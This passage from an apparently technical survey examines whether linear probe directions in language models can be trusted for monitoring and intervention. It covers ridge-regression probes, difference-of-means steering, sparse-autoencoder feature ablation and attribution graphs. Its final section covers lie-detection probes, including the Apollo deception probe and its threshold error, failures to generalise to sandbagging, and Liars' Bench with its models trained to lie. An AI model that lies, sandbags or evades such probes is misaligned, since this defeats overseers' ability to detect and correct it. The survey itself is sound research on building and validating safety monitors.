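where P_after is the separate probe's prediction after the intervention, P_goal is the prediction it should give, and δ is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. If the intervention is meant to erase a concept with k possible values, the goal is equal probability for each, and the distance is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the worst score is still 0. Selectivity S is 1 minus the change in the probe's prediction for a different concept, as a fraction of the largest change possible. The overall reliability is 2CS/(C + S), which is high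 only if both scores are high.

The test case was BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The interventions were meant to alter how BERT encodes the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", without affecting the number of the other noun, "keys". At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, so that singular becomes plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.83.

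This favours changing a concept's value over erasing it, but the comparison may be unfair to erasure. Erasing grammatical number is meant to leave an activation that encodes neither singular nor plural. The subject of an English sentence is always one or the other, so the separate probes were not trained on such activations, and Canby and colleagues suggest this as a reason for erasure's low scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same measures to newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

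The output also has to remain coherent. A model that produces gibberish no longer refuses, so counting only refusals would make the intervention look successful. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that ablation at the last layer can have too little effect or make the output collapse, and that automated judges err in opposite directions when they score the broken text. Fluent output also has to be checked for accuracy, since Qwen3-8B's reply about Pearl Harbor was readable but wrong.

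### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers who want to monitor or control a behaviour often validate a direction by showing that it detects the behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. The probe on the sum in our tiny model would pass both tests. A 2026 proposal adds a third test, projecting the direction out while the model generates text to see whether the behaviour becomes less common. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in four model families. In Gemma-2, one refusal direction passed the first two tests, but projecting it out raised the refusal rate by three points.

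The proposed procedure chooses between two versions of a direction, ablates the chosen one, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the resulting change in behaviour. It accepts the direction only if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero, and raises an alarm otherwise. In 22 test cases, it accepted the direction 17 times and raised an alarm five times, and all 22 decisions were counted as correct. This result is weaker than it sounds because the ablation test itself determined which directions counted as working. The score therefore mainly measures how well the procedure chose between the two versions, and the threshold for that choice came from the same data.

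Ablation is still worthwhile, because a direction can be statistically sound and have no effect on behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating directions associated with giving up an answer in three models. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the weaker one was clearly better than chance. Ablating the third, with a score of 0.778, reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold. When ablating a direction does not reliably reduce the behaviour, as in the first two models, there is good reason not to rely on that direction for control, but the model may still be using the same concept through another copy.

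## Why can the direction that reads best be the wrong one to act on?

Intervening along a probe direction can fail even when the model uses the concept and represents it only once. A probe's score depends on each weight multiplied by how much the activations vary in that direction, while an intervention along the probe direction depends only on the weights. A large weight on a direction where the activations hardly vary therefore has little effect on the score, but it can make the probe direction nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses.

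### How a nearly constant direction gets a large weight

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weights of probes that predict a quantity, such as a person's birth year. They describe activations by their principal directions, which are perpendicular axes chosen so that positions along different axes are uncorrelated. Ridge regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let z_j be the position of example j along one direction and f_j the quantity to predict, both shifted to average zero. The weight w has to minimise

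Σ(w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j, and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

Here cov is the sample covariance between position and quantity, which measures how strongly they vary together. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares, which has no penalty.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the quantity has a standard deviation of 1. The model uses one direction, along which the activations have a standard deviation of 3 and a covariance of 1.5 with the quantity. It doesn't use a second direction, along which the standard deviation is only 0.01. The true covariance along the second direction is zero, but in a sample of this size chance will typically produce one of about 0.01 × 1/√8,000 = 0.000112. Least squares divides this by the variance, 0.0001, and gives the unused direction a weight of about 1.1, compared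 with 1.5/9 ≈ 0.17 for the direction the model uses.

| Direction | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 1.5 / 9 ≈ 0.17 | 1.5 / 10.25 ≈ 0.15 |
| Unused | 0.000112 / 0.0001 ≈ 1.12 | 0.000112 / 1.2501 ≈ 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the unused direction gets almost seven times as much weight as the used one, and this ratio would grow without limit as the variance along the unused direction approached zero. The penalty adds 1.25 to both variances. That makes little difference to the used direction, which has a variance of 9, but it is 12,500 times the variance of the unused direction.

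The unpenalised probe still gets nearly all its information from the used direction, which typically contributes 0.17 × 3 = 0.5 to the score, compared with 1.12 × 0.01 = 0.011 from the unused one. But the probe's arrow points about 82 degrees away from the used direction. If we do an interchange along this arrow, with a source input 3 units further along the used direction than the base input, the activation moves only 0.07 units along the used direction. It moves 0.44 units along the unused one, which is 44 standard deviations. With the penalty, the same interchange moves the activation almost exactly 3 units along the used direction.

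A real activation may have thousands of unused directions. Least squares can use each one to reduce its average squared error on the training examples by about 1/8,000, no matter how little the activations vary along it. Four thousand of them would account for about half of the variation in the training sample by chance.

### Testing the directions by intervention

Emneby and colleagues call a direction intervention-faithful to the extent that changing it produces the correct new output, and not merely a different one. This requires a known function g that gives the right output for any value f of the quantity. If an intervention shifts the value by δf and the network then outputs ỹ, the intervention loss is the average of

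‖ỹ − g(f + δf)‖²

and a lower loss means a more faithful direction. For comparison, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction from the effects of interventions.

The first test used a four-layer transformer trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. The ideal prediction depends on how probable each state is, given the tokens so far. Both these probabilities and the ideal prediction can be calculated exactly, so the probabilities served as the concept for the probes to read and the interventions to change.

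The second test used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta. Each prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit was its guess at the decade. The team took 8,000 activations from layer 8, at the last token of the name. They then swapped one component of the activation between two people and compared the decade the model predicted with the source person's decade.

| Model | Direction | Error in reading | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
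|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe read the quantity best but had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, its loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Across the three directions in Llama, the more accurately a direction read birth year, the higher its intervention loss. DAS had the best effect, but its direction explained only about 31% of the variation in birth year. Its control was also far from complete, with a loss of 6.4, or a typical error of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades for no intervention.

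In Llama, testing on new examples would have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe. When Emneby and colleagues trained it on 80% of the prompts, its error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error went from 0.27 to 0.28. The same test did not reveal the problem in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, yet acting on its direction had no effect.

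The formula inflates covariance along a nearly constant direction, whatever its source. In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of one to eight tokens. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error, although Emneby and colleagues leave its origin open.

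In both models the intervention loss fell as λ grew and then rose again, so a larger penalty is not always better. The team chose λ by its intervention loss, from about a dozen values and on the same data. The results show that some ridge probes are fairly faithful, but not that choosing λ by accuracy, as most researchers do, would find one. The evidence comes from only one toy model and one model from 2023. The theory covers probes that predict a quantity, whereas most safety probes are logistic classifiers.

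### What the concept changes and what the probe reads

As λ becomes very large, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances. If the quantity is a yes-or-no label with equal numbers of each answer, the covariances point along the difference of means, so a difference-of-means direction is the extreme case of a penalised probe. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) makes the same connection for two-class problems, with ridge estimators lying between least squares and the mean difference.

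The two directions can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the sensitivity of a prompt (1 or −1) plus its formality, and the second is its formality alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the sensitivity exactly, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But if sensitive and harmless prompts are equally formal on average, the difference of means is (2, 0), because sensitivity changes only the first number. The second number contains nothing about sensitivity, and the probe uses it only to cancel out formality.

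Steering along (1, −1) would therefore change the model's record of formality as well. Ablating (1, −1) by projecting it out of the activation leaves half the sensitivity in the first number and moves the other half to the second, which held none before. A new probe could read it from either number. Projecting out (2, 0) removes the sensitivity completely.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe this difference with terms from neuroimaging. The probe is a "filter", which extracts the concept, and the difference of means is a "pattern", which shows how activations change with the concept. If Δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the least-squares filter is

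w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

Multiplying by the inverse matrix turns the probe away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, and skipping that step gives the pattern instead.

Fel and colleagues also place both on a single scale. For each direction, let R² be the squared correlation between positions along it and the label, and let V be the variance along it. They look for the direction that maximises

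R² × V^γ

With γ = 0, only correlation counts, which gives the least-squares probe. Setting γ = 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows further, the result approaches the direction of greatest variance, even if that direction is unrelated to the concept.

They tried a range of values of γ on a classifier of land birds and waterbirds, trained on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. To make the classifier rely on the bird, they penalised it for depending on a background direction. They then measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it got wrong most often. With the least-squares direction, this accuracy was only about 61% to 63%. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. The difference of means was therefore one of several good choices.

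The difference of means also has weaknesses. If the sensitive training prompts were more formal than the harmless ones, it would include formality, which the probe (1, −1) would still cancel. It also doesn't separate the signal the model uses from a copy it doesn't use, since both change with the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that difference-of-means steering works when the direction lines up with the model's output layer, and fails when the concept is present but not aligned with that layer.

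### Do difference-of-means directions steer language models better?

The clearest evidence for this comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each concept, it built a difference-of-means direction and a logistic probe from the same kind of labelled examples. Another model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that fails on any one of them gets a low score.

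| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two simple directions detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Both steered poorly compared with asking for the concept in the prompt. The direction that Wu and colleagues trained for detection and steering together did much better than either, which suggests that a direction meant for intervention should be trained on the effects of interventions. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so most of these concepts were easy to detect from the text alone.

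In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that the direction that best detected a concept in Llama-3.1-8B had a weaker steering effect than another direction. For recognising high-stakes conversations, a logistic probe had the best AUROC on new data, at 0.774 against 0.737 for the difference of means. For steering, they scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average negative example to the average positive one along it. At a strength of 2, the difference of means had an effect of 1.34 and the logistic direction only 0.32, where 1 is the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. They found the same pattern for deception.

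For sycophancy the pattern reversed. A difference of means taken at the last token was the best detector, while a logistic probe that learned which tokens to attend to was the best at steering. This may not be a real exception, because Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction. They steered with a difference of means averaged over all the tokens, which would have diluted the direction because most of their training replies differed only near the end.

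A direction can change how a model judges a behaviour without making the model behave that way, and the reverse can happen too. The effects above are changes in the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript shows the behaviour. When the model wrote its own replies, steering mostly made little difference. On the high-stakes conversations, the difference of means raised the rated behaviour only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. On sycophancy, a strength of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, but it pushed the model's yes-or-no judgement in the wrong direction and made the replies much less coherent.

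The choice of method does not always matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found nearly identical logistic and difference-of-means directions for compassion, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 in two models (1 means the same direction). For honesty, the similarities were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Different regularization penalties may explain some of the disagreement between studies. When the classes are balanced, a strong enough penalty turns a logistic probe towards the difference of means.

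Probe weights can also depend on which examples are in the training set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fitted each probe five times on different subsets of the questions. The two least similar versions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Another problem is that adding a probe's direction can disturb other concepts, as in the formality example. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports that plain addition promoted the intended concept but preserved unrelated ones less well than a method designed around the softmax.

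The best layer for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes conversations best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. For deception, the best detection layer was within the best range for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that handle several kinds of input and suggests that steering works best before the model has committed to a particular token. Intervening at the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be too late.

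### Chameleon and BAGEL

Intervening on a difference of means can also fail completely to control a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They ablated the direction given by the difference between average text and image representations while the models solved text-only problems. If the models use something learned from images to reason about space, the ablation should reduce accuracy more on navigation problems than on logic problems.

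In Meta's Chameleon-7B, ablation at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on logic by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. ByteDance's BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Ablating the direction from the understanding pathway lowered accuracy on logic by 7.3 points more than on navigation, but this difference was within the noise.

Probes found much the same information in Chameleon and BAGEL. Probes that used the whole activation distinguished navigation problems from logic problems almost perfectly, though the vocabulary alone would be enough for that. In a better test, Zhang and colleagues used only navigation problems and trained probes to classify whether the route ended ahead of or behind the starting point. Balanced accuracy was 0.807 in Chameleon and 0.795 in BAGEL.

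The directions were not equally informative, however. A probe that could use only the ablated direction distinguished the two kinds of problem with 100% accuracy in Chameleon and 72.9% in BAGEL. The ablation was also weaker in BAGEL, removing 30% of the component instead of all of it, although removing 50% gave no significant selective effect either. Ablating the direction from BAGEL's image-generation pathway did produce a difference of 16.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 53.6 points. The comparison shows that a given direction may not work even when the whole activation contains similar information, but it doesn't show that one model uses spatial information and the other doesn't.

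Even the Chameleon result is hard to interpret. The navigation problems ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, so guessing yes or no should be right about half the time. Chameleon scored 42.0% before the ablation and 14.4% after it. A model that lost only spatial information should score close to chance, so the ablation may have changed how the model answered or stopped it from giving a usable answer. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, so the damage was specific to this direction, but it may have extended beyond spatial reasoning.

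In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, a direction that strongly affected accuracy on one task was harder to read than random directions were on average. Zhang and colleagues found that ablating it at layer 8 cut accuracy by 75.7 points on problems about coloured objects and raised accuracy by 2.0 points on a logic task. A probe limited to this direction told navigation problems from logic problems 54.0% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Anyone using this probe to choose where to intervene would have passed over the direction. The probe might have done better on coloured objects, though, because it was tested on different problems from the ablation, which hardly affected navigation.

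## Do the same internal features drive the probe and the answer?

Ablating a whole direction can't show which part of it matters, as the idle and working copies in the tiny model illustrated. Two studies from 2026 therefore split activations into thousands of smaller components to test which ones affect the probe, which affect the model's output, and which affect both.

### Splitting an activation into features

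The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step assigns a strength f_i to each item on the list, called a feature, and the function σ sets most strengths to zero. The second step multiplies each strength by the feature's direction d_i, a column of W_dec, and sums the results to approximate the activation h. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "primary".

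The features an SAE finds are not necessarily the units the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values still did well at isolating concepts and at editing a model's answers. An ablation shows the effect of removing certain directions, whether or not the model is organised around them.

### Features of a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues applied an SAE with 16,384 features to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". Their probe direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

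They avoided logistic probes because the penalty changed which features had the largest weights while hardly affecting training accuracy. The unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one were both at least 98% accurate on their training data, but only 7% of the features in either probe's top 30 appeared in both.

Leaving out constants, the probe's score is approximately a sum over features:

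w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

The first ranking orders features by the size of c_i = w · d_i, which measures how well a feature's direction lines up with the probe. The second uses the model's preference between the two answers, M = logit(True) − logit(False), and computes

A_i = average of |∂M/∂f_i|

over the statements. This is how much M would change if the feature became slightly stronger.

The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, and the top 200 had 22. The overlap is small, but two random lists of 100 would share only 0.6 features on average. Wang and colleagues compared whole probe directions with gradients during the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and also found more alignment than control probes would give. For several concepts, this alignment peaked and then declined while the probe still performed well, so alignment measures more than how readable a concept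 is.

To test the features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted a chosen set S from the activation,

h′ = h − Σ f_i d_i, summed over the features in S

and counted how often the answer flipped. Every output was still "True" or "False". Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27% of answers. Probe-only features, which ranked highly for the probe but not for the model's preference, flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The gap between 27% and 6% is probably too generous, because the 6% matches the paper's results for sets of 16, and removing 16 shared features flipped only 13%. When the team chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, or about 30 statements in 800. Adding more shared features did not always help either. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with all 126, because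 the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

A further comparison used sets of 16 features throughout, averaged over five samples of 600 statements:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest effect on M per unit of strength | 5.4% | 6% |
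| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Unlike the third row, the first accounts for the strengths f_i. A feature that hardly fires can line up closely with the probe but contribute little to its score, like the nearly constant directions that least squares weighted heavily. Ranking by alignment can put such a feature on top, although removing it changes very little. Ranking by A_i has the same weakness because it also ignores how strongly a feature fires.

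The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does depend on something along that direction. But the attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights alone failed.

### More control, but not more honesty

In one run of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Some of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The removal flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

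Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the ablation gave control over the answer without making the model honest. From these figures, we estimate that about 74 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one and about 16 did the reverse. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the ablation mostly made it follow that instruction more often.

At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements, which is roughly what we would expect if the shared features supply evidence that a statement is true. But those may have been the closest decisions, because the instruction was already pushing the model towards "False" on them. In that case, any general push towards "False" would have flipped them first.

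The shared features also seem unlikely to affect the answer through what the probe reads. Removing 16 of them changed the probe score by only 5%, and removing 54 flipped more answers than removing the entire probe direction. This is possible because a feature's direction can lie only partly along the probe direction, and removing the feature also removes the rest. The 16 features that contributed most to the probe score are better evidence of a link, because removing them had a large effect on both the score and the answers.

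The method also requires an SAE that captures the signal the probe reads. For a probe that detects cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that signal. Removing SAE features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations, so removing them could not show whether the model used the signal.

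### Tracing what makes a probe fire

An SAE describes an activation at one layer, but not how the features there came about. A transcoder instead approximates the computation of a feedforward step:

MLP_ℓ(x_ℓ) ≈ Σ f_ℓ,i d_ℓ,i + b_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the input to the step at layer ℓ, and each feature has a strength f_ℓ,i and an output direction d_ℓ,i. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also add to the outputs of later layers, so a signal that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten.

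*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, each covering one prompt. The nodes include the active features, and the value of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. Researchers can follow the edges back from a target, usually the logit of the next token, to the words of the prompt.

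The graph holds attention patterns fixed and includes error terms for whatever the transcoder misses, so that the contributions add up exactly. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder version of an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also distinguishes reconstructing a layer's output well from replacing the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. In one test, a graph's estimates of how features influence each other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations.

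Error terms can also hide the whole explanation. When a user asked for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal features came from.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, kept the graph but changed its target. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces the score of a probe,

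S = θ · h

where θ is a difference-of-means direction of length 1. This makes it possible to study a concept that the next token doesn't express. If a harassment report quotes an insult and continues "The platform…", the model may predict "removed". An ordinary graph explains that word, while the new one explains how the insult became readable as toxic.

For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe and one for the next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B come from 50 prompts per concept:

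| Features removed | Toxicity: number | Score | Tokens changed | Truthfulness: number | Score | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 102.5 | 0% | – | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe-only | 190 | 41.3 | 0% | 168 | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output-only | 347 | 101.8 | 100% | 297 | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 166 | 36.5 | 38% | 190 | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's score by 60% and never changed the next token, while removing the output-only features changed every token and barely changed the score. The results were similar for sentiment and multi-step reasoning. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by less than a third but changed a quarter of the tokens, and most of the score depended on the shared features.

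The graphs also show what a probe responds to. Two first-layer features carried much of the toxicity signal, one for insults about intelligence and the other for swear words and slurs. The training data paired each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic. As Palit and colleagues expected, this prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords, but it can still detect the insults themselves. For truthfulness, the most informative feature activated on the names of cities and countries, which were common in the training statements.

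### Are knowing and saying separate?

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable circuits, but much of their evidence follows from how they selected the features. They chose the output-only features because the graph showed them contributing to the next token, so removing hundreds of them was likely to change that token. They excluded from the probe-only group any feature that the graph marked as important for the token, so removing that group was likely to change few tokens. They also did not remove random features for comparison. The size of the output-only group can't fully explain its larger effect, because for toxicity in Llama-3.2-1B it was smaller than the probe-only group and removing it still changed every token.

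The scores are more informative than the token changes. Probe-only features made up a non-negligible part of the toxicity score, but the shared features mattered at least as much. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score by 64% and the truthfulness score by 93%, so the probe and the answer are unlikely to use completely separate circuits.

A change in the next token is also a poor measure of a change in the response's meaning. It counts a switch between two synonyms but misses a change that begins one word later. Both a refusal and an answer can begin with "I", so a feature could determine which one follows without affecting the first word. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns also won't show the feature's influence if the feature acts by changing which earlier words the model attends to.

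*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) shows that the first token can have little effect on whether a model answers correctly. Kim and No made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers to school mathematics problems with its twentieth most likely first token, which had an average probability of about 1 in 77,000. It got 85.4% of the answers right, compared with 87.7% when it began with its most likely token. The rest of the text changed, so the first token affected how the model solved the problems much more than whether it succeeded. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often don't match the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and warned against relying on them for sensitive questions where refusals are likely.

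The True/False experiment largely avoids this problem because one word is the whole answer. For longer replies, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from whole turns of a conversation. In a 14-turn example, the model went from refusing to producing repetitive nonsense. The graph connected earlier features for AI safety and nuclear weapons to one for adversarial prompts, and that feature to the nonsense. A graph built from individual tokens led back to "JSON" and the names of chemicals. This is a single example, and the researchers assembled the readable part of the graph by hand.

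### Why shared features are the best candidates

If a concept affects the output, some feature must both carry the concept and influence what the model writes. Only shared features could do both, because probe-only features have no known effect on the output and removing output-only features leaves the concept score unchanged. Shared features need not produce words directly, since an attribution graph also includes features that act through later ones.

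Such a series may be common. Arad and colleagues scored features in Gemma-2 on whether they respond to particular words in the input and on whether strengthening them makes the model produce related words. Few features scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network mostly responded to the input, and those in the last third mostly promoted output. Strengthening an early feature for "primary" did not make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Some evidence suggests that features that detect a concept also control the output more often than this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features similar to a probe direction tend to steer about equally well, although picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the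 best strategy.

A feature shared by the probe and the answer may not connect the concept to the output. A model needs to represent Japan to judge whether "The capital of Japan is Osaka" is true, and it may also need to represent Japan to predict the next token. Removing a feature for Japan could therefore lower the truth score and change the next token even if the model's judgement of truth had no effect on its words. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the shared toxicity features changed 78% of tokens but raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67, so as a group those features were not supporting the concept.

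A feature's effect can also vary with the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had several related effects, while those involved in copying or rule-following had effects with little common structure. Testing a shared feature on one prompt, or averaging its effects over many, can therefore give a misleading picture of what it does.

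Swapping the shared features' strengths would be a stronger test than removing the features. Researchers could run the model on an insulting sentence, replace only those strengths with the ones from the sentence's polite version, and compare the full replies. If the shared features carry toxicity to the output, the model should respond as it does to the polite sentence, while still discussing the same topic. The paired sentences that Palit and colleagues used to train their probe would be suitable for this test.

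## How well do probes detect lying?

Researchers hope that probes can detect lies, even those that leave no trace in the text. A lie here is a statement that the model makes but believes to be false. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, take a model to believe whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. A false statement that the model believes is a mistake, and a good detector should ignore it. Reported detection rates range from 96% to almost zero, depending largely on which lies the probe was trained on and where the researchers set the cut-off for flagging a lie.

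### The Apollo probe

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on simple factual statements paired with a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, which asked the model either to be honest or to deceive. As *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes it, the method cuts off the last five words of each statement and trains the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. To judge a new reply, it averages the probe's score over all the reply's tokens and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests from a dataset called Alpaca. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this false-positive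 rate.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code pooled all token scores from the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the pool. It should have averaged the scores within each reply and used the 99th percentile of those averages. With this correction, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

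Suppose, for example, that we set the threshold on 100 honest replies. Of these, 98 have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies supply only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the 99th percentile of all token scores is 0. A threshold just above 0 flags both short replies, for a false-positive rate of 2%. To flag at most one reply in 100, the threshold has to be above 3, which would miss a lie with an average score of 2. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether short replies caused the problem in their case. But since the correction reduced the detection rate, the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

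The error affects only the threshold, so any AUROC for the same probe is still valid. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that small changes such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the detection rate.

The probe also has to work on lies unlike those in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four of the Apollo test sets. They trained a probe on the role-playing set and tested it on the other three. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Probes trained on each of these sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so a linear probe could separate the honest and deceptive replies in all of them, but training on the role-playing examples had led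 to the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars then limited the role-playing probe to about 14 principal directions, chosen using labelled examples of sandbagging. Its AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, although its weights still came only from role-playing. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, with no sandbagging examples, the AUROC was only 0.662.

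### Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Four open models wrote the replies: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-3-27B. One dataset asks the model whether a statement is true and instructs it to deceive. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if it is wrong and the model otherwise gets that statement right. In another dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew. Two datasets come from model organisms, which are models that Kretschmar and colleagues trained to lie.

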